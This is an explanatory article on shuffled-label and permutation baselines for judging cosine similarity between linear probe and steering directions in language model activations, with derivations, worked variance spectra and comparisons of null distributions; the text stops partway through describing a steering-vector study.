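# Shuffled-label and permutation baselines for similarity between linear probe directions

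## What does the cosine between two probe directions measure, and why does it need a baseline?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of d numbers for every token, called an activation or hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, d is 4,096. Much of the research on the inner workings of such models relies on the observation that a concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, meaning that activations for text with the concept lie further along the direction than activations for text without it.

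Researchers usually measure how close two probe directions are by the cosine of the angle between them. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) starts from this practice. A cosine is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because whether 0.2 is large or small depends on what else could have produced it.

### Probes and steering vectors

Our running example comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote sets of simple true and false statements, each on one topic, such as which country a city is in ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam") or what a Spanish word means ("The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'"). They ran models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family on every statement and kept the activation over the closing punctuation mark, because their earlier experiments suggested that the model stores information about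 the whole sentence there.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts "true" if w·x + b is positive, where x is an activation, b is a constant, and w is a weight vector called the probe direction. Training one probe on the cities and another on the translations gives two truth directions. We can then ask whether the model represents truth the same way for both topics.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A probe direction can also be used this way. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions on the city statements, added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false translations, and measured how far the model's output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model favoured TRUE as strongly as it does for true statements. The difference between the class means scored 0.77 and a logistic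 regression probe scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. So the fitting method can greatly change a direction's steering effect, even when the training statements are the same.

### Activations vary much more along some directions than others

Explaining why fitting methods disagree requires the covariance of the activations. For a large set of activations with their mean subtracted, the variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the points from the origin, measured along that direction. The covariance matrix S gives the variance along any vector u of length 1 as uᵀSu. The first principal component is the direction with the most variance, and each later one, up to the d-th, is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

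Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the first 500 to 800 of 4,096 principal components held 80% of the variance in the vectors that individual layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to the residual stream. If the variance were spread equally, 80% of it would take 80% of the components. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's activations on true and false statements.

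What varies along those few directions depends on the dataset. Marks and Tegmark built datasets whose statements vary little except in truth, and in the larger models the top two components separate true statements from false ones. But when they used activations from the last word of the statement instead of the punctuation mark, the top components sometimes tracked the word itself, and sentences ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that activations across question-answering datasets cluster mainly by task and secondarily by whether the answer is right.

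### The three usual estimators

The label y is +1 for true and −1 for false, μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the two classes, and δ = μ₊ − μ₋ is their difference.

The simplest estimator is the difference in means, which uses the gap as it stands:

w = δ

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that predict the labels best. Azizian and colleagues minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

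The first term grows when the probe is wrong or unsure, and the second keeps the weights small. Ridge regression swaps the logistic term for squared error, which gives a textbook solution in closed form. With equal numbers of true and false statements it is

w = ½(S + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty λ has real work to do, because activations often have more dimensions than there are training examples. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained ridge-penalised probes to predict whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint planted in the prompt. Every probe separated its training data perfectly for exactly this reason. On new examples from one of the datasets, a set of hard science questions called GPQA, the probes for single hints ranked a random positive above a random negative only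 61% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) divides out the spread inside the classes:

w = W⁻¹δ

Here W is the covariance around each class's own mean. S is computed without the labels, so it also includes the gap between the class means; for balanced classes, S = W + ¼δδᵀ. Below, "pooled covariance" means S, although Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte use it for W.

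These estimators are closely related. The standard formula for inverting a matrix plus a rank-one term shows that S⁻¹δ is a positive multiple of W⁻¹δ, so the two point the same way (this derivation is our own, not taken from a paper). Ridge regression therefore gives the LDA direction as the penalty approaches zero. A very large penalty outweighs S and gives the difference in means, and intermediate penalties give directions between these two. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also converges to the LDA direction, given unlimited data and classes with the same covariance.

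The direction that best separates two classes need not be the direction between their means. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained logistic probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would yield the correct answer when copied into a prompt that asks for the answer alone. To build directions for changing the model's answers, they used the class means instead of the probe weights, because a classifier's weights also cancel noise and so generally do not point from one class mean to the other. They report that this was true of their own probes. Marks and Tegmark explain why, using a case where the truth direction overlaps with another feature that varies in the data. If that feature is unrelated to truth, the overlap does not affect the difference in means, but logistic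 regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference.

The cosine between two different kinds of probe depends on how each probe is estimated as well as on how the model represents truth. It also depends on the coordinates the weights are expressed in. Many pipelines rescale every coordinate to unit variance before training. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) undoes this rescaling by dividing each logistic weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate, and drops the constant b, before taking any cosine.

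### What researchers read into a cosine

For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. At 1 the vectors point the same way, at 0 they are orthogonal (at right angles), and at −1 they point in opposite directions. The sign is meaningful only if both vectors run between corresponding classes in the same order, for example from false to true.

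Researchers usually take a high cosine as evidence of a shared feature. Nguyen and colleagues built steering vectors that make a model more likely to acknowledge a planted hint, one vector for each of four kinds of hint. In the largest model they tested, three of the four vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. But cosine only loosely matched behaviour. A vector from another dataset, taken at an early layer, transferred its effect without aligning with the vectors from the other datasets.

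Researchers have also used low cosines as evidence against a shared direction. Azizian and colleagues trained truth probes on seven question-answering datasets, called most pairs near-orthogonal because their cosines were below 0.5, and argued against a universal truth direction. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) drew a similar conclusion from differences in means between correct and incorrect answers on three benchmarks. In three of their five models, every cosine was below 0.16 in absolute value, and they inferred that the models represent different notions of correctness in separate subspaces.

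A negative cosine suggests that a probe has picked up something whose relation to the label flips between datasets. In plots of the principal components for LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw that true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter version, both kinds of statement separate along the same direction.

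Inferring from a low cosine that two directions differ is the least reliable of these inferences, because noise alone can push a cosine well below 1. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five estimators on the same behaviour and interprets values well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". *Concept Direction Reliability* fitted the same concept on two halves of the data, divided by topic. For English text in one model, the differences in means from the two halves had a cosine of 0.858, and the logistic weights only 0.516. When activations were averaged over the text, these figures fell to 0.724 and 0.182. The layers had been chosen to suit the differences in means, so the ranking of the two methods is provisional. Still, a cosine of 0.182 between two probes for the same concept is a reason for caution before using a low cosine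 to declare two concepts distinct.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues raise a different objection. Probes trained separately on two kinds of truth may each miss a direction that works for both, and in their experiments a single probe trained on all the kinds together performed well on all of them. A high cosine also does not rule out further directions specific to one domain.

### The random-direction null

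To judge whether a cosine is large, we need a null distribution, which is the distribution of cosines we would expect if the two directions were unrelated. The most common choice in this field is the distribution of cosines between two directions drawn uniformly at random from all directions in the space.

If we rotate the space so that v lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of u, a random vector of length 1. That coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is zero. The squares of its d coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Since the mean is zero, the variance of the cosine is also 1/d, and its standard deviation is 1/√d. The exact density at a cosine of z is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2), which is very nearly a normal curve in high dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer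 LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this density as a baseline for text embeddings.

| Dimension d | Example | Standard deviation 1/√d | A cosine of 0.2, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | a text-embedding space | 0.036 | 5.5 |
| 2,048 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.022 | 9.1 |
| 3,584 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.017 | 12.0 |
| 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 12.8 |
| 8,192 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.011 | 18.1 |

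Suppose the city probe and the translation probe in Llama 3.1 8B have a cosine of 0.2. The angle between them is then 78 degrees, and only 4% of the squared length of one lies along the other. Yet the probability that two random directions have a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸, so compared with random directions, this small overlap would be overwhelming evidence for a shared truth direction.

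If random directions were the right comparison, many of the pairs that studies report as "near-orthogonal" could count as strongly aligned. The largest cosine that Armstrong and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, which had the cleanest separation of any model they tested, was 0.10. That is more than six standard deviations from zero. The threshold of 0.5 that Azizian and colleagues used, in a space of 3,584 dimensions, is thirty standard deviations from zero.

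Uniformly random directions are probably the wrong baseline, because they don't depend on where the activations vary, while every estimator above builds its direction from activations. Patrawala and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared the outputs of adjacent layers. Against random directions, a cosine of −0.1 was a six-sigma event. They then paired one layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token, which preserves the distribution of each layer's outputs. The standard deviation doubled to 0.033, so the same cosine became a three-sigma event. Layer outputs are not probes, so the factor of two does not carry over. But random directions may overstate significance for probes too, since the covariance of the activations affects even a probe fitted to nonsense labels.

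### Shuffling the labels

A label permutation tests for this directly. It keeps every activation as it is and randomly reassigns the existing labels, so the number of "true" labels stays the same but their connection with the statements is gone. A hundred statements, half of them true, allow about 10²⁹ labellings, so in practice one draws a random sample. For each shuffled labelling of the city statements, one refits the probe in exactly the same way and computes its cosine with the translation probe. These cosines form a null distribution based on the real activations and fitting procedure.

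The shuffled-label baseline tests whether meaningless labels would have given this cosine. If shuffled probes often have cosines of at least 0.2 in absolute value, then the observed 0.2 is no evidence that cities and translations share a notion of truth, even if random directions would rarely have a cosine that large.

The right way to shuffle the labels depends on what the baseline needs to rule out. Suppose that, by an accident of the dataset, most of the true city statements mention European countries. A free shuffle breaks the labels' link to continent as well as their link to truth, so a probe that had learned only "Europe" could beat the shuffled ones. Shuffling separately within each continent preserves the link to continent, and so tests whether the labels carry any information beyond it.

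## Why do probes trained on shuffled labels still align with real ones?

If we randomly split 100 statements about cities, half of them true, into two groups of 50, the groups' mean activations will differ slightly. If the cities vary a lot in fame, one group will by chance contain a few more famous cities than the other, and the difference between the means will have a sizeable component along whatever direction tracks fame. The difference will have only a tiny component along directions in which the statements hardly vary.

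A shuffled-label direction tends to lie along the directions where the activations vary most. If a real probe also lies partly along those directions, the two will overlap. The overlap is negative as often as it is positive, so the average cosine stays at zero while the spread around it grows.

### The covariance of a shuffled difference in means

Suppose the shuffle assigns n₁ "true" labels and n₀ "false" labels to n statements. Let m be the mean of all the activations and δ̃ the difference in means under the shuffled labels. The activations labeled "true" are a simple random sample from a fixed set. *A randomization-based perspective of analysis of variance* (2016) starts from the same fact to analyze tests on randomly assigned groups. The mean and covariance of δ̃ follow in four steps. This derivation is our own, as are those below that cite no paper.

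1. The mean of a simple random sample equals m on average. This holds for both groups, so δ̃ averages zero.
2. Because the sampling is without replacement, the mean of the "true" group has covariance (1/n₁)(1 − n₁/n)S, where S is the pooled covariance.
3. The two group means, weighted by group size, must average to m. The "true" group's mean therefore fixes the other one, and δ̃ equals n/n₀ times the distance of the "true" group's mean from m.
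4. Multiplying the covariance in step 2 by (n/n₀)² gives

Cov(δ̃) = (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) S

This is exact if S has n − 1 in its denominator. δ̃ is also approximately normal, by a central limit theorem for finite populations, if no small group of statements dominates the data. Brain-imaging researchers tested whether shuffled weights are normally distributed in *Decoding the perception of pain from fMRI using multivariate pattern analysis*. They refitted a classifier on 2,000 random relabellings of the trials, and a standard test rejected normality for fewer than 0.01% of the null distributions of individual weights.

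### From the covariance to the cosine

Let u be the direction of a real probe, scaled to length 1, such as the translation probe from the running example. Its cosine with the shuffled direction is u·δ̃/‖δ̃‖. The numerator has mean zero and variance (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)uᵀSu. The squared length ‖δ̃‖² averages (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) tr S, where tr S, the trace of S, is the total variance summed over all principal components. The factor in front cancels, which leaves

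standard deviation of cos(δ̃, u) ≈ √(uᵀSu / tr S)

The standard deviation of the null cosines is the square root of the share of the total variance that lies along the real direction. If 4% of the variance of the city activations lies along the translation probe, the cosines between shuffled city probes and the translation probe are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2.

More data makes a shuffled difference in means shorter, but a cosine ignores length, so collecting more statements does not narrow this null. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for paired data, where the sample size also cancels. The formula predicted a spread of 0.606, close to the measured 0.577.

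For two directions from independent shuffles, the same reasoning gives

standard deviation ≈ √tr(S²) / tr S = 1/√D, with D = (tr S)² / tr(S²)

D is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. It equals d if every principal component has the same variance, and k if k components share all the variance equally. The random-direction null, whose standard deviation is 1/√d, is therefore the special case in which activations vary equally in all directions. If the earlier estimate of fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model is read as a participation ratio, the standard deviation would be above 0.10, compared with 0.011 for random directions.

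The two shuffled probes may also come from different datasets, with covariances S and S′. The standard deviation is then √(tr(SS′) / (tr S · tr S′)), which is large only if the two datasets vary along the same directions.

The overlap also depends on both vectors. If u is uniformly random, the variance along it averages tr S/d, and the formula gives 1/√d however unequal the variances are, so a shuffled direction is no closer to a random direction than two random directions are to each other. If the variance along a real probe is below the average for the space, the shuffled null is narrower than the random one, so the random baseline is too strict.

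### A worked spectrum

Suppose that activations in 4,096 dimensions have one principal component with variance 400, fifteen with variance 40, and 4,080 with variance 0.5. These numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from a particular model. The total variance is 400 + 600 + 2,040 = 3,040, and the squared variances sum to 185,020. The effective dimension is therefore 3,040²/185,020, or about 50, and the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between two shuffled directions is 0.141.

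With 100 statements split evenly between two shuffled labels, the difference in means typically has a length of 11 and a component of 4 along the strongest direction. With 10,000 statements, both are ten times smaller, at 1.1 and 0.4, so their ratio is the same.

| Where the real direction lies | Variance along it | Share of total variance | Null standard deviation | A cosine of 0.20, in standard deviations |
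|---|---|---|---|---|
| along the strongest component | 400 | 13% | 0.363 | 0.6 |
| where a typical shuffled direction lies | 61 | 2.0% | 0.141 | 1.4 |
| along one of the fifteen | 40 | 1.3% | 0.115 | 1.7 |
| uniformly at random | 0.74 | 0.02% | 0.016 | 12.8 |
| along one of the 4,080 | 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.013 | 15.6 |

The cosine of 0.20 between the city probe and the translation probe was 12.8 standard deviations from zero when compared with random directions. When compared with shuffled-label probes, it could be anywhere from 0.6 to 15.6 standard deviations from zero, depending on the translation probe's direction. For a typical high-variance direction, it is 1.4 standard deviations from zero.

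Nguyen and colleagues used random directions in spaces of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions as the baseline for their steering vectors, so any cosine above 0.05 in absolute value counted as more than three standard deviations. In this spectrum, two shuffled differences in means would routinely exceed 0.05. The cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 they found for three vectors would still exceed three standard deviations.

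These formulas are approximate because they divide one average by another. A shuffled direction with an unusually large component along the strongest direction is also unusually long, which limits its cosines. For normally distributed directions with this spectrum, a numerical calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.122 instead of 0.141. About one in ten pairs of shuffled probes then has a cosine of at least 0.20 in absolute value, compared with a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁸ for random directions.

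The shape of the distribution changes too. *Axis Tour* (2024), a paper on word embeddings, shows that the cosine of two random vectors approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/d if the coordinates are independent, have the same variance and none of them dominates the inner product. In this spectrum one component contributes 86% of tr(S²), so the last condition fails badly. The cosines cluster near zero and have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, so it's risky to convert "1.4 standard deviations" into a p-value using normal tables.

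Most of the spread also depends on that one component. The standard deviation of the similarity between their shuffled probes would fall from 0.141 to 0.052 if the city and translation statements had different strongest directions, each weak in the other dataset, and were otherwise alike.

### Background variance and the real class gap

The variance along a real probe can be large because of background variation unrelated to the labels, such as the fame of a city, or because of the difference between true and false statements. The pooled covariance includes both, and shuffling the labels leaves the distance between the two class means in the data.

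As before, S = W + ¼δδᵀ for balanced classes, with the within-class covariance first and the class gap second. Let g be the gap's share of the total variance, ¼‖δ‖²/tr S. The null variance then splits into two terms:

uᵀSu / tr S = uᵀWu / tr S + g · cos²(u, δ)

If the translation probe points along the real city difference in means, u, and the gap between the classes makes up 10% of the total variance, then the probe's cosine similarity with shuffled directions has a standard deviation of at least √0.10, or 0.32, even with no background variance along u. Allowing for the varying length of the shuffled direction lowers this to 0.29. A 10% gap is far larger than chance would produce, since a meaningless labelling of n statements gives a gap of only about 1/n of the total variance, or 1% for 100 statements. The gap may well be a large share of the variance on Marks and Tegmark's curated true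 and false statements, where the top two principal components separate the classes in the larger models.

Tracing a single shuffle shows how the leak happens. Let r be the fraction of statements whose shuffled label matches the real one, minus the fraction whose label does not. If the shuffle puts a "true" label on 28 of the 50 true statements, and so on 22 of the 50 false ones, r is 0.12. The shuffled difference in means is then

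δ̃ = rδ + ε

where ε is the difference in means that the same shuffle produces in the activations after we subtract each class's own mean. The shuffled probe contains 12% of the real class gap. With more statements r shrinks, but ε shrinks at the same rate, so the leaked part keeps its share of the direction.

Because of this leakage, counting standard deviations can badly understate the evidence. If the observed city probe is the difference in means itself, the leaked part of a shuffled cosine is the observed cosine multiplied by r‖δ‖/‖δ̃‖, which is typically about √g in size. The observed cosine can therefore never be more than about 1/√g null standard deviations from zero. When g is 10%, that limit is 3.2, even for two probes that agree perfectly. Counting how many shuffled cosines exceed the observed one is much less affected, because the factor is then around 0.3 and leakage alone rarely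 produces a shuffled cosine as large as the observed one.

Subtracting each class's mean from its activations before shuffling removes the leak. The covariance of the shuffled difference becomes (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)W, and the null standard deviation becomes √(uᵀWu / tr W). In the worked spectrum, suppose the class gap lies along the strongest component and supplies 304 of its 400 units of variance. Those 304 units are 10% of the total variance. Subtracting the means then cuts the null standard deviation for a real probe along that component from 0.363 to 0.187.

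The ordinary shuffle tests whether the labels have any connection with the activations. If they have none, there is no real gap between the class means to leak into the shuffled probes, and the null distribution is correct. If they do have one, the null distribution is wider than background variation alone would make it. Subtracting the class means before shuffling shows how large the cosines would be from background variation only. However, this step uses the real labels to prepare the data, so the real labelling is no longer just one of many equally likely ones, and the permutation test becomes approximate rather than exact.

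### Ridge and logistic probes

A ridge probe has the direction (S + λI)⁻¹δ, where λ is the penalty. Shuffling changes δ and leaves S as it was, so the shuffled ridge probe is the shuffled difference in means multiplied by a fixed matrix. It has mean zero, and its variance along a principal component with variance s is proportional to

s / (s + λ)²

When s is well below λ, this is roughly s/λ², so stronger components get more weight, as they do for the difference in means. When s is well above λ, it is roughly 1/s, so stronger components get less weight. The maximum is at s = λ, so the penalty determines which part of the spectrum a shuffled probe points along.

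The table applies this to the same spectrum, assuming many more statements than dimensions.

| Penalty λ | Share of null variance in the 16 strong directions | Effective dimension | Standard deviation between two shuffled probes | A cosine of 0.20, in standard deviations | Standard deviation against a real probe along the strongest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | under 0.01% | 4,080 | 0.016 | 12.8 | 0.0006 |
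| 40 | 7% | 1,851 | 0.023 | 8.6 | 0.039 |
| 400 | 23% | 253 | 0.063 | 3.2 | 0.195 |
| 4,000 | 31% | 66 | 0.123 | 1.6 | 0.334 |
| very large (difference in means) | 33% | 50 | 0.141 | 1.4 | 0.363 |

On the same activations, changing only the penalty changes the null standard deviation of the similarity between two shuffled probes by a factor of nine. With a weak penalty, ridge probes here are almost as spread out as random directions, so using a random baseline would introduce little error. A weak penalty also reduces the leak from the class gap, because a large gap makes s large along its own direction and a weakly penalised probe gives such directions little weight.

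That near-random result depends on the flat floor of the spectrum, where 4,080 directions have equal variance. Without a penalty, the null variance along a direction with variance s is 1/s, so a few directions with very little variance can dominate the probe. If 100 of the 4,080 had a variance of 0.005 instead of 0.5, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between two unpenalised shuffled probes would rise from 0.016 to 0.072, while for the difference in means it would barely change. A penalty of 0.05 would prevent this, because those 100 directions would then have no more null variance each than the others. The risk therefore arises when a few directions have far less variance than the rest and λ is too small to damp them.

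Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, showed how the same weighting affects probes with real labels. In a two-dimensional example, they multiplied the coordinate that carries the concept by 1,000. The classifier's weight on that coordinate shrank in inverse proportion, which turned its direction away from the concept, while the difference in means still pointed along the concept. They then inserted known concepts into images, such as a timestamp or extra brightness, and measured the true direction as the change in activations. At all 13 convolutional layers of an image model, the difference in means was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the classes better. They also list sensitivity to the penalty as a weakness of classifier weights. A shuffled-label null is also sensitive to the penalty, so it has to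 use the same one as the real probe.

Logistic regression has no closed form, but its loss is nearly quadratic when a strong penalty keeps the probe's outputs small. Expanding the loss to second order gives the direction (S + 4λI)⁻¹δ, so a logistic probe with penalty λ behaves like a ridge probe with penalty 4λ. It can be hard to tell from software settings how weak the penalty is. In scikit-learn, the default C = 1 corresponds to λ = 1/n, or 0.001 for 1,000 statements, which is close to zero on the scale of this spectrum.

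Stopping training early widens the null distribution, even without a regularization penalty. When gradient descent starts from zero weights with balanced classes, its first step points exactly along the difference in means, and only later steps correct for the covariance.

### Fewer statements than dimensions

Researchers often have only a few hundred statements but several thousand dimensions. With n statements, S has at most n − 1 directions with nonzero variance, and every estimator discussed here gives weights in their span. Two shuffled probes fitted on the same statements therefore have cosines with a standard deviation of at least 1/√(n − 1). For 100 statements, this minimum is 0.10, more than six times the random-direction value in 4,096 dimensions, even if the underlying activations vary equally in all directions.

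For the difference in means, the extra spread arises because a small sample makes the variances in S more unequal than in the population, which raises 1/D by about 1/n. In the worked spectrum, the standard deviation between two shuffles of the same 100 statements is about √(1/50 + 1/100), or 0.173, instead of 0.141. The extra term matters whenever someone fits probes for two concepts on the same texts, but it disappears if the city and translation statements are different texts.

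With so few statements, a probe without a penalty can fit any labelling perfectly, and ridge regression converges to the shortest weight vector that does so. The weak directions themselves act as a penalty, so this vector need not lie along the weakest ones, even though the 1/s rule suggests it would. In the worked spectrum, the weak directions add about 2,040 to the squared length of every statement's activation and very little to the inner product of two different statements. In the ridge formula, this has the same effect on the strong directions as a penalty of 2,040/n, which is about 20 for 100 statements. The similarity between two unpenalised shuffled probes then has a standard deviation of about 0.018 if they are trained on separate sets of 100 statements, and at least 0.10 if they share the statements.

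*Sign-Consistency Based Variable Importance for Machine Learning in Brain Imaging* describes a similar shortcut for support vector machines, which are classifiers that maximise the margin between the classes. The paper explains that when measurements far outnumber patients, as in brain scans, nearly every training example constrains the margin, so a least-squares fit approximates the classifier well. The weights of this fit are a fixed matrix times the vector of labels, so the mean and variance of each weight under random relabelling can be calculated from those of the labels, without refitting.

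### Concept activation vectors as random vectors

The closest published theory comes from research on image classifiers, where probe directions are called concept activation vectors (CAVs). A CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates activations for examples of a concept, such as stripes, from activations for other examples. Users typically draw the other examples at random, so a new draw gives a different vector.

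Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that a concept activation vector computed as the difference in class means has mean μ₂ − μ₁ and covariance Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the class covariances and n₁ and n₂ are the class sample sizes. This result is for real labels and fresh samples, so the true gap between the classes appears in the mean and not in the covariance. If the two classes have the same covariance, the covariance of the vector equals the one that shuffled labels give after the class means are subtracted from the data. The noise in a real probe then spreads along the same directions as the null with class means removed.

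Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, keep the concept examples fixed and let the number N of random reference examples grow. For the difference in means, the total variance of the concept activation vector is exactly tr Σ/N, where Σ is the covariance of the reference activations. For penalised logistic regression, they prove that the vector is asymptotically normal around a limit β∞, with covariance of order 1/N. The vector's covariance has a sandwich form, with a matrix of activation variance between two inverse matrices that contain the penalty. They prove a similar result for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use.

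Their theorem doesn't cover permuted labels, but one special case comes close. Suppose the concept is meaningless, in the sense that its n examples have the same mean activation as the reference examples. The limit β∞ is then zero, all the weights inside the theorem's formula equal 1, and the covariance reduces to

(1/N) (Σ + λ′I)⁻¹ Σ (Σ + λ′I)⁻¹, with λ′ = λ/n

Its variance along a component with variance s is proportional to s/(s + λ′)², which matches the ridge result. We derived this special case ourselves, and it requires many more reference examples than dimensions. It suggests that the ridge formula describes logistic probes trained on meaningless labels fairly well, even without a strong penalty.

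Wenkmann and Garreau also measured the variability for classifiers of images, tables and text, and for models that combine images and text. They drew N reference examples, with N between 10 and 300, fitted 50 vectors at each size, and repeated this ten times. The variance fell roughly as 1/N for every estimator. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) brings these results together and describes the 1/N rate as close to universal among realistic ways of computing a CAV.

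Shuffled probes can still align with real ones when the sample is large. A larger sample makes a real probe more stable, because its mean is not zero and the noise around it shrinks. A shuffled probe is only noise, and the cosine divides out its length, so the spread of the cosine stays as large as before. TCAV scores, which record how often moving along a CAV raises a class's score, behave similarly. They keep only the sign of each effect, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the scores often stops falling as N grows, even as the CAV becomes more stable. They attribute this to inputs on which the concept has almost no effect, where small changes in the vector flip the sign.

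A stronger penalty also makes probes less variable while spreading out the cosines between shuffled ones. Wenkmann and Garreau found the drop in variability for CAVs in an experiment on tabular data. This agrees with the formula, since s/(s + λ)² falls for every component as λ rises. The cosines spread out because it falls proportionally fastest for the weak components, so the strong ones make up more of the remaining variance.

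### Networks trained on random labels

Like linear probes, the first layer of a neural network can align with the data covariance when trained on random labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved this in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* for normally distributed inputs with mean zero, starting weights with no preferred direction, and labels independent of the inputs. Under these assumptions, the trained first-layer weights have mean zero, and their covariance has the same principal directions as the covariance of the inputs.

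The proof uses symmetries of the input distribution, meaning rotations or reflections that leave it unchanged, such as flipping the sign of one principal component. These also leave the distribution of the starting weights unchanged, and applying one to both the inputs and the starting weights transforms the weights in the same way after every step of gradient descent. The distribution of the trained weights therefore has the same symmetries, so its mean is zero and its covariance is aligned with the principal directions of the data. The argument holds for any loss function, with or without a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and for networks of any depth, the simplest being a linear probe.

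Symmetry determines the directions but not how much variance the weights have along each one. Maennel and colleagues measured this variance. In all their experiments, it rose and then fell as the variance of the inputs along a direction increased, or did only one of the two. They suggest, without a formal argument, that the weights learn faster along directions with more input variance, but that training limits the very strongest directions because they would otherwise dominate the rest. The ridge formula also rises and then falls, with its peak at s = λ. The resemblance may be only partial, because their networks had several layers and were trained without a penalty on the weights.

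The alignment also held for small colour photographs, which are not normally distributed. The principal directions of the first-layer weights stayed close to those of the image patches throughout training, with both real and random labels. Networks pre-trained on random labels learn a new task faster, even after rescaling the weights to their original length. In a small network, drawing new first-layer weights from a normal distribution with the learned covariance reproduced nearly all of that gain. The gain there therefore came mostly from the covariance of the weights and depended little on the individual random labels.

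## How do shuffled-label baselines differ from random-direction baselines?

On the worked spectrum above, the random-direction and shuffled-label nulls for the same real direction differed in width by a factor of more than twenty. Measurements on real models show gaps that large, but also one case with no visible gap. The size of the gap depends heavily on how one draws the null directions, and researchers have used at least five methods. The last column of the table gives our own calculation of the standard deviation of the null cosines when the real direction lies along the strongest component of the worked spectrum.

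| Null | How to draw a direction | What it preserves | What it destroys | Null standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random directions | draw from the whole sphere | the number of dimensions | everything about the activations, the labels and the fitting method | 0.016 |
| Top principal components | draw uniformly within the k strongest components | the subspace with the most variance | differences in variance inside that subspace, the labels, the fitting method | 0.25 for k = 16 |
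| Covariance-matched Gaussian | draw from a normal distribution with covariance S | the variance along every direction | the labels, the fitting method | 0.363 |
| Weights permuted across coordinates | keep the real probe's weights but shuffle which coordinate each one belongs to | the set of weight values, including the number of zeros | the match between weights and coordinates | 0.016 |
| Shuffled labels with refitting | permute the labels and fit the probe again | the activations, the class sizes, the fitting method | the link between labels and activations | 0.363 for a difference in means, 0.039 for ridge with λ = 40 |

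The covariance-matched null is as wide as the shuffled-label null for a difference in means because a shuffled difference in means is roughly normal with a covariance proportional to S. For unpaired data, drawing from this Gaussian avoids refitting. The covariance-matched null can be badly wrong for other estimators. Here it is nine times too wide for the ridge probe, and it would be too narrow for a real direction along a weak component that a lightly penalised probe favours.

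Permuting a probe's weights gives almost the same spread of cosines as drawing random directions, even though it looks more realistic. For two unit-length vectors of d weights, with mean weights w̄ and ū, the cosine after randomly permuting one vector has mean d·w̄·ū and variance (1 − d·w̄²)(1 − d·ū²)/(d − 1). If both mean weights are near zero, the standard deviation is about 1/√(d − 1), regardless of the covariance of the activations (again our own derivation).

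### Three nulls for one steering vector

In *SteerCheck*, Luo and colleagues compared three kinds of null on a single steering vector. They built the vector from 128 pairs of examples about sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user regardless of the facts. They took activations from layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. For pair i, let dᵢ be the activation for the non-sycophantic example minus the activation for the sycophantic one. The steering vector is the average of the dᵢ, rescaled to length 1.

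They drew 320 directions from each of three null distributions: uniformly random directions, random directions within the top eight principal components, and sign-randomised directions. To make a sign-randomised direction, they flipped the sign of each dᵢ with probability one half before averaging. Flipping the sign swaps the two members of a pair, so this is the paired version of shuffling labels.

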